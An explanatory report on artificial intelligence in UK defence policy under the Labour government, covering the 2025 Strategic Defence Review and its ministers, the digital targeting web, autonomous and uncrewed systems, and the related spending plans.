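# Artificial intelligence in British defence under Labour: the ministers and the 2025 Strategic Defence Review

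## The ministers, the reviewers and how the review was made

The Strategic Defence Review (SDR) is the Labour government's plan for British defence over the decade to 2035. Labour won the July 2024 general election, and within two weeks Prime Minister Sir Keir Starmer launched the review and appointed three people from outside government to lead it: Lord Robertson, General Sir Richard Barrons and Dr Fiona Hill. Their report, *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), appeared on 2 June 2025. The Reviewers put a shift towards artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy first among their five-year priorities for the non-nuclear forces, and asked for a protected fund to speed up the adoption of AI. John Healey, then Defence Secretary, accepted all 62 of their recommendations. He left the post a year later, and two people have held it since.

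### The politicians and the Reviewers

Healey ran the Ministry of Defence (MOD) from 5 July 2024 to 11 June 2026. According to his government biography, *The Rt Hon John Healey MP*, he was campaigns director of the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, before entering Parliament, and was a minister from 2001 to 2010, including time at the Treasury.

Two of his junior ministers had a part in defence AI from the start. Maria Eagle was minister for procurement and industry from 8 July 2024 to 6 September 2025, according to her official biography, *The Rt Hon Maria Eagle MP*. Her duties included science, research and Defence Digital, the ministry's information technology organisation, though the government's description of her post, *Minister of State (Minister for Defence Procurement and Industry)*, does not mention AI by name. Luke Pollard, a Plymouth MP and the son of a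 submariner, began as Minister for the Armed Forces. His first public connection with AI in that job was answering MPs' questions about the software that helped to analyse evidence for the review.

The Reviewers' foreword describes them as "a politician, a soldier, and a foreign policy expert". Robertson, who led the review, had been Defence Secretary and then Secretary General of NATO, according to *Prime Minister commissions new Strategic Defence Review* by the technology trade association techUK. He had also overseen the previous Labour government's defence review in 1998. Barrons had commanded Joint Forces Command, which ran capabilities shared by the Army, Navy and Royal Air Force. Hill, a specialist on Russia, had advised in the White House. None of them was a technologist by career, though Barrons's old command had looked after the forces' common information systems. Six others made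 up the Defence Review Team, including the former Conservative defence minister Sir Jeremy Quin.

### What Labour inherited

The new ministers had earlier work on AI to build on. In June 2022 the Conservative government had published a Defence AI Strategy, which committed the MOD to adopting the technology across its work, and the ministry had set up a Defence AI Centre to help. The Centre also advised companies. In DSEI Gateway News' *SME plays major role in delivering UK's Strategic Defence Review* (2025), the co-founder of a small software firm, Oxford Dynamics, credited the Centre's feedback with helping the firm turn research into a working product. The Centre's current status is unclear. The Reviewers gave it no part in Recommendation 29, which called for the AI fund and a new Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre, and the duties the government published for its defence ministers in 2026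 do not mention it. These omissions do not show that the Centre has closed, and it may survive inside a larger body.

A Commons committee had meanwhile taken up the gap between policy and practice, examining Britain's ability to develop and deploy military AI. It called military AI "a reality with which Defence must engage" and cited Ukraine's use of AI to analyse battlefield data and assess damage. The Reviewers found "pockets of excellence", such as the Army's Project ASGARD, which uses data to speed up reconnaissance and strikes. Elsewhere, they wrote, the loss of central funding, inconsistent technical standards and a lasting shortage of digital skills had held the ministry back. The MOD also took an average of 6.5 years to award a contract for projects worth more than £20 million. An AI strategy alone could do little about these problems, which helps to explain why the Reviewers focused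 so much on organisation.

### How the Reviewers worked

Under the terms of reference, *Strategic Defence Review 2024-2025* (2024), Healey oversaw the review, the three outsiders led it, and the MOD supplied the secretariat from its headquarters. Ministers settled some questions before the work began. Britain would keep its nuclear weapons, NATO would remain the cornerstone of defence, and support would continue for Ukraine and for AUKUS, the submarine and technology partnership with Australia and the United States. They left technology open, and the themes for study included "the rapid and consistent application of Digital Age technologies".

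Money was the tightest limit on the Reviewers. Their plan had to be affordable on a "trajectory to 2.5%" of gross domestic product (GDP), when defence took 2.3% and the government had set no date for reaching the higher figure. The MP Lincoln Jopp asked whether they would list useful things that the budget could not cover, and Robertson told a committee of the UK Parliament that these were the terms they were living with. In February 2025, when the Reviewers were already drafting, Starmer said that spending would reach 2.5% from April 2027, with an ambition of 3% in the next Parliament if economic conditions allowed. The Reviewers greeted this "with relief" and judged their plan affordable over ten years "given these promised new resources", so their judgement depended partly on a rise to 3% that the government only hoped to make.

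The review had three phases. From July to September 2024, the Reviewers put 23 propositions about defence to the MOD and outside experts, and opened a public call for evidence. About 1,700 individuals and organisations sent in more than 8,000 responses, about 800 of which came from the MOD, the forces and veterans. In October and November, 27 panels with more than 150 experts in total tested the MOD's answers to the propositions. The Reviewers then made decisions and drafted the review until May 2025, consulting allies and other departments as they went.

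The panels brought in academics, retired officers and former officials, but all six members of the Defence Review Team also chaired panels, so the challenge did not come wholly from outside. The Reviewers kept Healey, Starmer and the Chancellor informed throughout, and describe the review as done "with, and not to" the ministry. They also credit many of their recommendations to ideas that defence leaders already held. This probably made the report easier to carry out. Healey's acceptance of every recommendation is also less surprising, since little in the report can have been new to him.

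The review also had a Citizens' Panel, the first in a British defence review. Its members, drawn from a cross-section of society, visited four defence sites, including the headquarters of Defence Digital at Corsham, and questioned staff. At RAF Waddington, one member urged investment in people, arguing that technology is of no use to those who cannot work it. The Reviewers print such remarks as quotations alongside their own argument, so it is hard to tell whether the panel changed any recommendation.

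### AI in the making of the review

The ministry used AI to help staff analyse the evidence for the review, which included more than 2.2 million words of responses. Pollard disclosed this in October 2024 and said that the three Reviewers alone made the decisions on drafting, according to Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*. When the outlet requested the program's name under freedom of information law, the review's secretariat refused, saying that disclosure could harm future strategy and operations. It did reveal that the program ran in a segregated cloud, cut off from the ministry's other systems.

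When MPs asked for more detail, Pollard (2024) said in a written answer, *Strategic Defence Review*, that the ministry had awarded the contract under an exemption for research and development, but he did not name the company. MPs also asked whether a person would first read every submission in full. Pollard did not confirm this, but replied that AI was no replacement for human involvement and that the tool freed the team for "detailed reading and discussion".

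Oxford Dynamics identified itself as the supplier the day after publication, announcing that its AVIS platform had sorted and summarised the responses on data infrastructure from the American company Palantir. Its co-founder Edward Jackson told DSEI Gateway News that staff could trace every conclusion back to its source. If this worked as he described, it is a useful safeguard against invented or distorted findings. It is much weaker against omission, because an analyst who checks a summary against the passages it cites will not notice a good argument that the software left out. Some such aid was perhaps unavoidable, given the number of responses and the month or so between the close of the call for evidence and the middle of the panel sessions. But Pollard's answers do not establish how much of the evidence anyone read without it.

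### Recommendations and promises

The published document has three forewords, by Starmer, Healey and the Reviewers, which readers easily confuse with the recommendations. The wording usually shows which is which. The Reviewers write that the MOD "should" or "must" do something, whereas Healey's list begins "We will" and often attaches a sum of money. Healey made more promises in *Strategic Defence Review oral statement*, when he presented the report to the Commons. The table compares the Reviewers' recommendations with Healey's promises on matters related to AI and the size of the force.

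| Matter | The Reviewers' recommendation | The ministers' promise |
|---|---|---|
| Digital targeting web, a network linking sensors to weapons | Deliver it in 2027, with a first usable version in 2026 | Spend more than £1 billion on it |
| Autonomous systems | Bring them into the forces in high numbers within five years | Double investment in this Parliament |
| AI adoption | Create a protected Defence AI Investment Fund | No sum for the fund in the foreword or the statement |
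| Army's fighting power | Aim for a tenfold increase in lethality, measured against a conventional armoured brigade | Make the Army "10x more lethal" |
| Army's size | A small increase in regular soldiers when funding allows | Aim for at least 76,000 full-time soldiers in the next Parliament |

Healey went beyond the report in places and dropped some of its qualifications. He presented the tenfold figure as a plain commitment, although the Reviewers had described it as an aim and given a baseline. The blank entry for the AI fund matters more to this subject. Healey accepted the recommendation along with the other 61, which committed the government to the policy, but ministers left the amount of spending to a later Defence Investment Plan.

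The government also influenced the Reviewers. In March 2025, before they reported, it announced UK Defence Innovation, a body with at least £400 million a year to buy new technology from companies. The Reviewers then included this body in their chapters.

### The Integrated Force and the offices behind it

Most of the Reviewers' hopes for AI depend on a change in how the forces are organised. Britain has long had a "joint" force, in which the Army, Navy and Royal Air Force cooperate on operations. In practice, the Reviewers argue, each service designs, equips and trains itself separately, and the three come together only on the battlefield. In an Integrated Force, a single military authority would first design the whole force, and the services would then build and train their parts to fit. All three would share a common digital foundation of data, networks and AI. This matters for AI because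 software that combines a ship's radar picture with a drone's video needs both in compatible formats, and separate procurement tends to produce systems that cannot exchange data.

The Reviewers wanted the design of the force to keep changing as threats and technology change, and set no fixed list of equipment for a fixed date. They asked for an annual statement to the Defence Secretary on what had changed in the design, and for a yearly evaluation against measures such as the speed of decisions and the rate at which experiments turn into equipment in use.

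Three offices have to deliver this:

- The Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces, designs and directs the force. The holder now commands the heads of the individual services, which earlier holders did not.
- The National Armaments Director is in charge of getting and supporting what the force needs. The remit covers innovation, procurement, infrastructure and Defence Digital.
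- The Chief Information Officer sets the common technical standards, including those for data and cyber security, and has authority over the core digital platform.

The first two get their present powers from Defence Reform, a reorganisation that Healey began before the Reviewers reported. From April 2025 it divided the ministry into four parts: the Department of State, a Military Strategic Headquarters under the Chief of the Defence Staff, the National Armaments Director's group and the nuclear enterprise. It also replaced ten budget holders with four. The Reviewers endorsed the programme and made their plan depend on it, saying that Defence Reform will determine how well defence does what the SDR sets out.

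RUSI's *Strategic Defence Review*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, found the practical meaning of the Integrated Force "still difficult to divine", partly because the report's later chapters return to treating the services separately. It also pointed out that the concept was already in the propositions the Reviewers circulated at the outset. The consultation therefore tested an idea the Reviewers already had. RUSI also noted how much now depends on the National Armaments Director. The Reviewers seem to have recognised the risk of overload, since they advised the Director to concentrate on industry and international partners and to delegate the management of purchases. Responsibility for digital work is also awkwardly divided. The military headquarters states what it needs, the Director's group contains the organisation that supplies it, and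 the Chief Information Officer sets the standards. If they disagree, the Defence Secretary is the person above all three.

### Changes of minister in 2025 and 2026

Changes of minister therefore matter. The first was modest. In September 2025 Eagle left the government and Pollard moved to a new post, Minister of State for Defence Readiness and Industry. An archived version of his official page, *Luke Pollard MP*, lists "Artificial intelligence and innovation" and oversight of the National Armaments Director's group among his duties.

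On 11 June 2026 Healey resigned in a dispute over defence spending, as The Brussels Times reported in *United Kingdom*. That evening the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial appointment* (2026) announced his successor, Dan Jarvis, a former Army officer, and the departure of another defence minister, Alistair Carns. Jarvis lasted 40 days, the shortest term of any Defence Secretary, according to Army Technology. Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July and brought Healey back as Chancellor of the Exchequer some six weeks after his resignation. The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) confirmed Healey's appointment. Wes Streeting, who had been Health Secretary until May, became Defence Secretary on 20 July. His official duties, listed in *Secretary of State for Defence*, include carrying out the SDR.

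Three of Streeting's junior ministers now share responsibility for AI. Pollard, reappointed on 21 July, leads on "AI capability and industry", according to his current page, *Luke Pollard MP*, and is Streeting's deputy. Louise Sandher-Jones, a former Intelligence Corps officer who became Minister for the Armed Forces in June, is responsible for "AI innovation for the force", according to her page, *Louise Sandher-Jones MP*. Calvin Bailey, a former RAF transport pilot, became Minister for Veterans and People the same month, and his brief in *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for Veterans and People)* includes "AI innovation for organisational skills". *Lord Coaker*, the defence minister in the House of Lords, has served since July 2024, and he and Pollard provide the only continuity in the ministerial team.

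The Reviewers asked officials to report to the Defence Secretary every quarter on the common digital platform, and to report by July 2026 on whether the armed forces could rely on their most important data flows. The post of Defence Secretary changed hands twice in the six weeks before the July deadline.

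## The digital targeting web

The digital targeting web is the main item in Recommendation 5 of the SDR, which also sets the July 2026 deadline on data flows. It is a planned network connecting what the Reviewers call sensors, deciders and effectors. Sensors, such as radars and satellites, detect things. Deciders weigh the information and choose a response. Effectors act on the target, either physically or by other means such as disabling its computers. Once the three are connected, a commander should be able to use any suitable effector against a target that any sensor has found, whichever service owns them.

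*The Strategic Defence Review 2025* gives the digital targeting web little more than a boxed paragraph and a diagram. In its example, a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a target, and an F-35 aircraft, a drone or an offensive cyber operation then disables it. The review says that AI will inform the web but doesn't explain how. On the day of publication, a defence official told Janes that AI would manage the cloud system holding the data.

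*Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a RUSI paper by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), describes targeting as the process of matching military capabilities to targets in order to achieve a commander's goals. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff have located in advance, often days or weeks ahead, while dynamic targeting deals with those that emerge during operations. The Reviewers' example suggests dynamic targeting, but RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* found in 2025 that the early work seemed to focus on deliberate targeting. The benefits may therefore reach planning offices before they reach ships or aircraft.

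### A worked example

Two later documents provide much of the detail: the Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which describes the ministry's needs to companies, and a briefing by POST, the office that advises Parliament on science and technology. Suppose a British force is serving with NATO in the far north of Europe, and an enemy air-defence radar on the coast threatens its aircraft.

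| Step | What happens | Where the detail comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A satellite picks up signals from the radar | The SDR has a sensor in space or on a ship; the radar is an illustration |
| Share | The location and type of signal pass over the network to a headquarters | The SDR describes the network; the content of the message is inferred |
| Identify | Software combines the signals with other intelligence and suggests what the object is | Ministry of Defence; the SDR mentions AI only in general terms |
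| Confirm | The commander learns that a drone is nearby and uses it to check | POST, in an example about a tank |
| Rank the options | Software compares an F-35 strike, a drone strike and a cyber operation | The SDR names the effectors; the Ministry of Defence describes the matching |
| Decide | A person checks the target against the rules and chooses | The SDR has "deciders"; the Ministry of Defence describes the human check |
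| Act | The F-35 destroys the radar, or a cyber operation shuts it down | The SDR |
| Assess | Sensors look again to see whether the attack worked | Tollast and colleagues; the SDR's example stops at the attack |

In this example, the web mainly gives the commander more choice. An air commander who knows only about the aircraft under his own command will probably send one. The web might also show him that a drone is closer, or that cyber specialists could disable the radar without an explosion. The cyber option would usually depend on work done long before, because specialists need to understand an enemy system before they can disrupt it.

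### What lies beneath the web

The web is separate from the weapons it would direct. The F-35's bomb is an effector, and it would work the same way if the pilot had received the target by radio. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person directing each step. The web doesn't require such weapons, since it could operate entirely with crewed aircraft, and they could operate without it. The distinction would weaken if software took over the decider's job, because the network and its effectors would then act together as a very large autonomous weapon. The ministry tells companies that humans must remain "in the loop".

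The web is built on a common digital foundation that many other military tasks also need. Logistics staff, for example, could use it to track spare parts. Defence Digital is trying to supply much of this foundation through its Digital Backbone programme, which, according to POST, brings together 11 sets of digital services.

Two parts of the foundation matter particularly for targeting. The first is a data fabric, software that connects information held in different places and formats so that users can see it as a whole. The ministry expects differences in ownership and secrecy to prevent it from keeping all the data together, and the fabric does not require a single database. In the radar example, it would let an analyst see the satellite's signals and the drone's video on the same map while each stayed in its own system.

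The second is the Secret Cloud, a computing platform for storing and sharing information classified as Secret. Recommendation 5 makes the web dependent on at least partial access to it. In 2025 RUSI expected the cloud to reach full capability soon, but noted that it appeared to have already missed two deadlines. Classification also creates a problem that more computing power cannot solve. A satellite image may be classified above the drone operator's clearance, so the system has to pass on the target's location without revealing how anyone found it.

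The Strategic Defence Review proposes a Digital Warfighter group of regular and reserve personnel, civilians and industry staff, who would deploy alongside conventional troops. They would analyse battlefield data and get the most from drones and AI, and the MOD could recruit and pay them on special terms. Under Recommendation 5, the MOD would also protect digital spending and each year move at least 10% of spending on its main digital platforms from current to next-generation capabilities.

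### The case for the web

The Reviewers' argument, which they do not set out step by step, rests on four claims: that faster decisions win wars, that connecting the forces makes decisions faster, that a single clear mission will succeed where earlier digital programmes failed, and that the web will deter enemies simply by existing.

*I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (Chatham House, 2025) states the belief in speed most plainly. It uses the term "tempo dominance" for the idea that the side that learns and adapts fastest wins. Recent wars lend this some support. Ukraine's DELTA system has a module for planning strikes, and the Ukrainian government reported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day with DELTA's help in 2025, according to POST. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, some reports counted nearly 900 strikes in the first 12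 hours.

These numbers measure activity, however, and an army can hit many targets without winning. Tollast and colleagues stress that staff must assess each attack to avoid repeating an ineffective method. They also attribute the pace of the Iran campaign to decades of collected data, so preparation mattered as well as quick decisions. One European general described wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day, which would be of limited use to a force with missiles for only a few hundred. A supporter of the web could reply that scarcity makes good choices more valuable. That is sound, but it supports improving decisions more than speeding them up.

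Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, argued in Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will inevitably mean more civilian casualties. The ministry answers that people will check the software's recommendations. Whether that protects civilians depends on how much time and information those people have, and pressure for speed tends to reduce the time.

Connecting targeting systems should remove some delays, and probably some mistakes, if staff no longer have to copy coordinates from one system into another. But commanders also wait for permission. Tollast and colleagues point out that ministers and senior officials keep some decisions about very sensitive targets for themselves. A network can get the facts to a minister sooner, but an officer could make the decision only if the minister agreed to delegate it.

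Cyber attack is a more serious difficulty. The Reviewers called the ministry's existing cyber risk "intolerable" and wanted it to retire old systems. Connecting more sensors and weapons would give an attacker more ways in, and false data from one sensor could mislead commanders far away. An enemy could also jam the radio links. The UK Defence Journal's *UK Digital Targeting Web minimum product due this year* reports that Rear Admiral Paul Stroude, a senior officer at Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, has named "zero trust" designs among his priorities. A zero trust system continually checks the identity of users and devices, including those already inside the network. The ministry also wants backups of essential data and computing close to the front line, so that units can continue when they lose contact. These precautions are sensible, and a network with several routes for data may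 survive damage better than a single link. But in March 2026 the ministry was still asking companies how to keep data available when communications fail, which suggests that it did not yet have a full answer.

The ministry's own record is the main reason to doubt the third claim, about the single mission. Britain began a similar effort, called Network Enabled Capability, more than two decades ago. RUSI described the more recent Next Generation Communication Network as delayed and poorly defined, and found that the ministry did not fully know what its digital systems contained. In the Chatham House article, the member of the review team also blames cuts to digital work, which the ministry made to pay for older equipment programmes. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare* compares Britain's new concepts to the Revolution in Military Affairs,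 an older theory that information technology and precision weapons would transform war. On that view, the Reviewers had returned to an old ambition and still had to explain why it would work this time.

They said a concrete task would force the services to share data, which general appeals for integration had failed to do. RUSI saw the logic but doubted that the task was concrete. The web had no end state or measurable outcomes, so it would be hard to judge its success beyond saying that the forces were more connected than before. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command led the work but had limited power to compel anyone, while the National Armaments Director's group handled the technology and each service improved its own targeting. Officials accepted that these arrangements were imperfect but defended a loose design as the best way to keep up with changing technology. In *Military Intelligence*,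 a written answer to MPs in January 2026, Pollard (2026) announced a Defence Targeting Enterprise Office to coordinate the work.

By November 2026 there was better evidence for the Reviewers' approach. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* found significant progress on the concept and the technical integration, and judged the foundations strong. Its author, Noah Sylvia, considered the effort to organise the ministry's digital systems around targeting arguably as important as targeting itself. But his first two recommendations were to give the web's leaders more authority and resources, and to publish the technical design and standards that companies need. The mission seems to have given people a common purpose, but its leaders do not yet have enough power to settle disagreements about money and standards.

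The last claim, that the web's "very existence contributes to deterrence", is the hardest to test. Deterrence depends on what an enemy expects, and much of the web will be secret. An enemy who knows about the ministry's difficulties may also discount the web or see it as an attractive first target. Public exercises could reduce some of these doubts by showing allies and opponents what the forces can do. Even then, the deterrent effect would depend on the web working under attack, so this claim adds little to the other three.

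### Trials and suppliers

The services had begun building parts of the web before the Strategic Defence Review named it. Alongside the Army's ASGARD, the Review lists the Royal Navy's EVE and the RAF's NEXUS, which also connect forces with other equipment to provide "machine-speed decision support".

ASGARD is intended to help soldiers find and attack targets at much greater distances. In 2025 the Army took a prototype to Exercise Hedgehog, a NATO exercise in Estonia. Army Technology's *Next UK ASGARD iteration test due to take place in Q2 2026* reported that another test was due the following spring. In May 2026 hundreds of soldiers took part in Exercise Arrcade Strike, where the Army used the targeting web as part of ASGARD. NEXUS passes information directly between aircraft and ground units. The Navy is developing a Maritime Fighting Web to link scattered ships and uncrewed vessels. Pollard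 has said this will be the naval part of the larger web, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK to link missile warning into digital targeting network*.

The web has had at least one trial outside the Army. Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin told Janes in March 2026 that the UK Commando Force had tested the web's first version in Norway. Such exercises can show that troops can use the equipment in the field, but they are weaker evidence about the whole web, because its value depends on all the services exchanging data at once while an enemy tries to stop them. RUSI therefore recommended tests at a realistic scale. Steadfast Defender 2027, a large NATO exercise, is an obvious opportunity, and RUSI had already identified it as the likely measure of success.

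The web will consist of multiple products, and the ministry has spread the work among many suppliers. Under a July 2025 tender, 26 companies won contracts to develop AI software supporting the Army's targeting decisions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*. The contracts cover the "Decide" part of targeting, roughly the identifying and ranking steps in the radar example.

Having many suppliers makes the ministry less dependent on any one of them, but its funding arrangements favoured large firms. In 2025 RUSI reported that the teams running the web would have no dedicated money to spend until 2027. Companies would have to use existing defence contracts or work in the hope of later payment, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. POST warned that reliance on international technology companies could create a security risk. One of the ministry's safeguards is to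 keep ownership of its data ontologies, which define for software what counts as a tank, for example, and how it relates to other objects. If a supplier owned them, replacing that supplier could mean rebuilding much of the system.

### Money and deadlines

The MoD made its promise of more than £1 billion a few days before the SDR appeared (Dunton, 2025, *MoD announces £1bn investment in digital battlefield technology*). The Defence Investment Plan, published on 30 June 2026, added £1.8 billion, according to Rozouvan's report for Janes, *UK DIP 2026*. Spending up to the financial year 2029/30 includes £740 million for the Secret Cloud and for connecting sensors, deciders and effectors, and £420 million for the Digital Backbone. These two sums total £1.16 billion, close to the original promise, but it is not clear how they relate to the additional £1.8 billion.

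Under the plan, a much larger sum, at least £17 billion, would go to the backbone and the web between 2030 and 2035. That period falls after the next general election, so a future government will decide whether to spend the money.

The first usable version, or minimum viable product, is due by the end of 2026. In *Military Intelligence*, Pollard (2025) told MPs in December 2025 that officials were still defining what the product would contain. In a further answer with the same title, Pollard (2026) outlined it in January as the digitisation of selected targeting processes. Strasdin promised an "incremental uplift" by the end of the year to the version tested in Norway. In early December the ministry still had a few weeks left, and it will probably be able to say it has met the deadline. That is a modest test, which the ministry chose after accepting the recommendation.

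What counts as delivery in 2027 has also changed. RUSI understood that the government had promised full operational capability by the end of that year. Pollard said in December 2025 that there was no target date for full implementation, and in January 2026 that the ministry remained committed to a "wider" web by 2027. Officials have said they aim for better targeting by 2030. The 2027 deadline now looks like a stage in a longer programme, and the ministry could reasonably claim to have met it with several important connections still missing.

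The report on data flows and the Digital Warfighter group were also due in July 2026. The recommendation did not require the ministry to publish the report, so outsiders might not learn of it even if it arrived on time. The group's effect should be easier to see, because it was meant to relieve a shortage of skills. That shortage outlasted the deadline, and in November RUSI was still urging the ministry to find more digital skills and capacity for the organisations that design, check and operate the web.

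## Autonomy, AI and the money to pay for them

Recommendation 29, on the shift towards autonomy and AI, covers the machines and software that the targeting web would connect. To support the shift, the Reviewers asked the MOD to have a Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre working in basic form by February 2026 and to create a protected Defence AI Investment Fund that would start with the most promising uses. Protecting the fund stops large equipment projects from absorbing its money, a danger that *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* raises in its chapter on innovation.

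The Centre is now open in Swindon. The UK Government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) gives it £310 million over four years to set common standards for uncrewed systems and work out how companies can get regulatory approval for new ones. Jarvis told Parliament in his statement, *Defence Investment Plan*, that he opened the site on his first day as Defence Secretary. That was in June 2026, four months after the Reviewers' deadline, although staff may have started work earlier.

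### Uncrewed and autonomous systems

An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard, but a person may still fly it. Crews on the ground control the RAF's Reaper and its successor, Protector, over a data link, watching the aircraft's cameras and deciding when to fire.

An autonomous aircraft does some of its own flying. StormShroud, a new RAF drone, supports the pilots of F-35B and Typhoon jets by "blinding enemy radars", according to Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026). A pilot in combat has little attention to spare for steering a second aircraft, so a drone in this role needs to manage much of its own flight, even if a person chooses its task. The rules for each system determine who decides to use a weapon, whether the system is described as autonomous or as using AI.

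Ministers often treat "uncrewed" and "autonomous" as equivalent. The investment plan promises more than £5 billion for "advanced uncrewed systems" in its foreword and for "autonomous systems" in its summary, and Jarvis told MPs that the money was for drone warfare. The total therefore doesn't show how much Britain is spending on machines that can act with little human direction.

### The high-low mix

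The Reviewers wanted each service to have a "high-low mix" of a few expensive, mostly crewed machines and many cheaper ones. The cheaper machines can cover a larger area, and commanders can accept losing them.

The Royal Navy plans to use autonomy and AI to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic, under a plan called Atlantic Bastion. Expensive Type 26 frigates and P-8 patrol aircraft would work with cheaper uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles, which would spread sensors over a much wider area. AI would sort through the sounds they collect, and a frigate or an aircraft could investigate any possible submarine it picked out. Autonomy is especially useful underwater because radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so a vehicle may spend long periods out of contact. The Navy launched Atlantic Bastion in December 2025, and the investment plan adds £1.5 billion over four years. The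 aim is to have the first large autonomous vessels in service by 2030.

The Army's version is Recce-Strike, short for reconnaissance and strike, the approach behind Project ASGARD. The Reviewers suggest a "20-40-40" force mix of 20% crewed platforms, 40% reusable machines such as surveillance drones, and 40% consumables such as shells and single-use attack drones. The crewed platforms would control the rest. The Reviewers don't say whether the percentages refer to numbers, cost or firepower.

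They claim this approach could make the Army ten times more lethal than a conventional armoured brigade, a formation built around tanks and other armoured vehicles. But they do not define lethality, which could mean the number of targets a brigade destroys in a day, the distance at which it can hit them, or the losses it inflicts for each loss it suffers. RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* (2025) asked what the figure meant and when the Army should reach it. The head of the Army already wanted to double fighting power by 2027 and double it again by 2030, a fourfold increase, and RUSI could not tell how this fitted with the tenfold claim.

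The investment plan repeats the tenfold figure without giving the baseline and assigns more than £20 billion to it. This is more than the £19.2 billion that the plan allots to the whole land domain, so the £20 billion presumably includes money from other budgets, such as munitions. Much of the spending is on traditional equipment. The Boxer, Ajax and Challenger 3 armoured vehicles will receive £4.4 billion, compared with £1.6 billion of new investment in drones and ASGARD. An MOD official told Janes that "we're spending like crazy" on the three vehicles. This is compatible with a high-low mix, since a tank costs far more than a drone, but it means the MOD will not save money by giving up expensive machines for cheap ones.

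In the RAF, drones would accompany crewed fighters to carry extra sensors and missiles or jam enemy defences. The StormShroud drone is due to enter service in 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* (2026). The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a more ambitious uncrewed fighter, has £300 million and should have a demonstrator flying by 2030. The crewed fighter that Britain is developing with Italy and Japan has £8.6 billion over the same four years. The Reviewers expected crewed aircraft to remain central until AI was trusted enough to take over more of the work, and the budget reflects that expectation.

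The chapter containing Recommendation 29 calls for uncrewed and autonomous systems "in high numbers" within five years. The quantities in the investment plan are modest so far, with up to 24 armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters by 2030 and up to 24 long-range surveillance drones by 2029. Larger numbers would have to come from a £400 million programme for expendable systems and weapons and from at least £210 million for one-way attack drones and similar munitions. The plan gives no quantities for either.

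### How far Ukraine's lessons apply

The Reviewers say that autonomy and AI would bring greater accuracy, greater lethality and cheaper capabilities, "as in Ukraine", but they offer no figures. Healey notes in his foreword that drones now kill more people in the war than traditional artillery does. This is good evidence that uncrewed weapons are lethal, but weaker evidence for autonomy, because the total includes deaths from drones that soldiers steer by video as well as from drones that software guides.

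Autonomy probably helps accuracy most where the enemy is jamming radio links, since a drone that can finish its flight alone doesn't need a link. The benefit depends on the software recognising the right target, which the enemy will try to prevent with decoys and camouflage.

The claim about cost is sound for individual weapons but less certain for a whole force. A single-use drone is much cheaper than a guided missile, but an army that uses thousands of them also needs factories, operators and a steady supply of parts. Britain's recent experience in the Middle East further complicates the argument, because the RAF fitted Typhoons with a weapon that destroys drones at a fraction of the price of the missiles they had been using. This made a crewed aircraft cheaper to use, and autonomy had little to do with it. Cheap drones change the economics of war as long as they force the other side to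 spend more on stopping them, and that advantage can shrink quickly.

Britain would also fight in different conditions. Jarvis told MPs that it would be reckless to ignore Ukraine's lessons, but added that "we are not Ukraine". Britain belongs to NATO, has nuclear weapons and sends forces to places as different as the Arctic and the Gulf. Ukraine is defending its own territory, with workshops and factories fairly close to the front, whereas a British force would have to transport its drones and maintain them far from home. The lessons apply most directly to the Army's troops in Estonia, who are preparing for a land war against the same enemy. They apply less easily to hunting submarines, which requires large vehicles that can stay at sea for long periods. Even on land, the investment plan keeps artillery because it works in all weathers.

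RUSI thought it fair to ask whether the Reviewers had relied too heavily on one war, but found wide support for their ideas in research on other subjects. It also noted that they treated drones as vital but not as a panacea. That is true of their proposals as a whole, which keep tanks, frigates and crewed jets, though the short passage on Ukraine is less careful.

How quickly Ukraine changes its equipment may be the most useful lesson and the hardest to copy. Ukrainian forces find out within days whether a new drone survives jamming, while British forces in peacetime rely on exercises. Taskforce KINDRED, which develops and buys equipment for Ukraine, gives the MOD some of this experience indirectly, including through work on a drone boat and a low-cost ballistic missile. The investment plan leaves much of the spending after 2030 unallocated so that the forces can buy technology that does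 not exist yet. This is sensible when designs change so fast, but it also lets ministers put off some difficult choices.

### Checking the spending promises

The government made three main promises about money for new technology in 2025. The investment plan repeats or revises each of them.

| Subject | Promise in 2025 | Investment plan, 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Defence Innovation | At least £400 million a year | £1.6 billion in total |
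| Novel technology | At least 10% of equipment procurement each year | 12% in the first two years, then 15% and 16% |
| Autonomous systems | More than £4 billion in this Parliament | More than £5 billion in total |

The £1.6 billion for UK Defence Innovation is £400 million multiplied by four. Inflation will reduce what the money can buy. The organisation opened in July 2025 and was due to reach full capability a year later. It has set up a team to adapt commercial technology to urgent military problems.

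The plan meets the 10% target for novel technology on the MOD's figures, but more than a third of the money counted towards it is in a category called "other". Without that category, the share would be about 7% in 2026/27 and would reach roughly 10% only in 2028/29. Some of the "other" spending may well be novel, since the target includes quantum technology, for example, which has no separate line in the table. But outsiders can't check this from the table, and a loose definition would make the target much easier to meet.

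The promise on autonomous systems is the most confusing. An early summary of the review said that the government would double its investment in them during this Parliament. Healey's foreword in the web text, updated on 8 July 2025, promises only to "invest in world-leading innovation in autonomous systems" and doesn't explain the difference. The UK Government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* put the figure at more than £4 billion, with nearly £1 billion more for laser and other directed energy weapons. Its £5 billion total therefore includes directed energy weapons, while the £5 billion in the investment plan is for autonomous systems alone.

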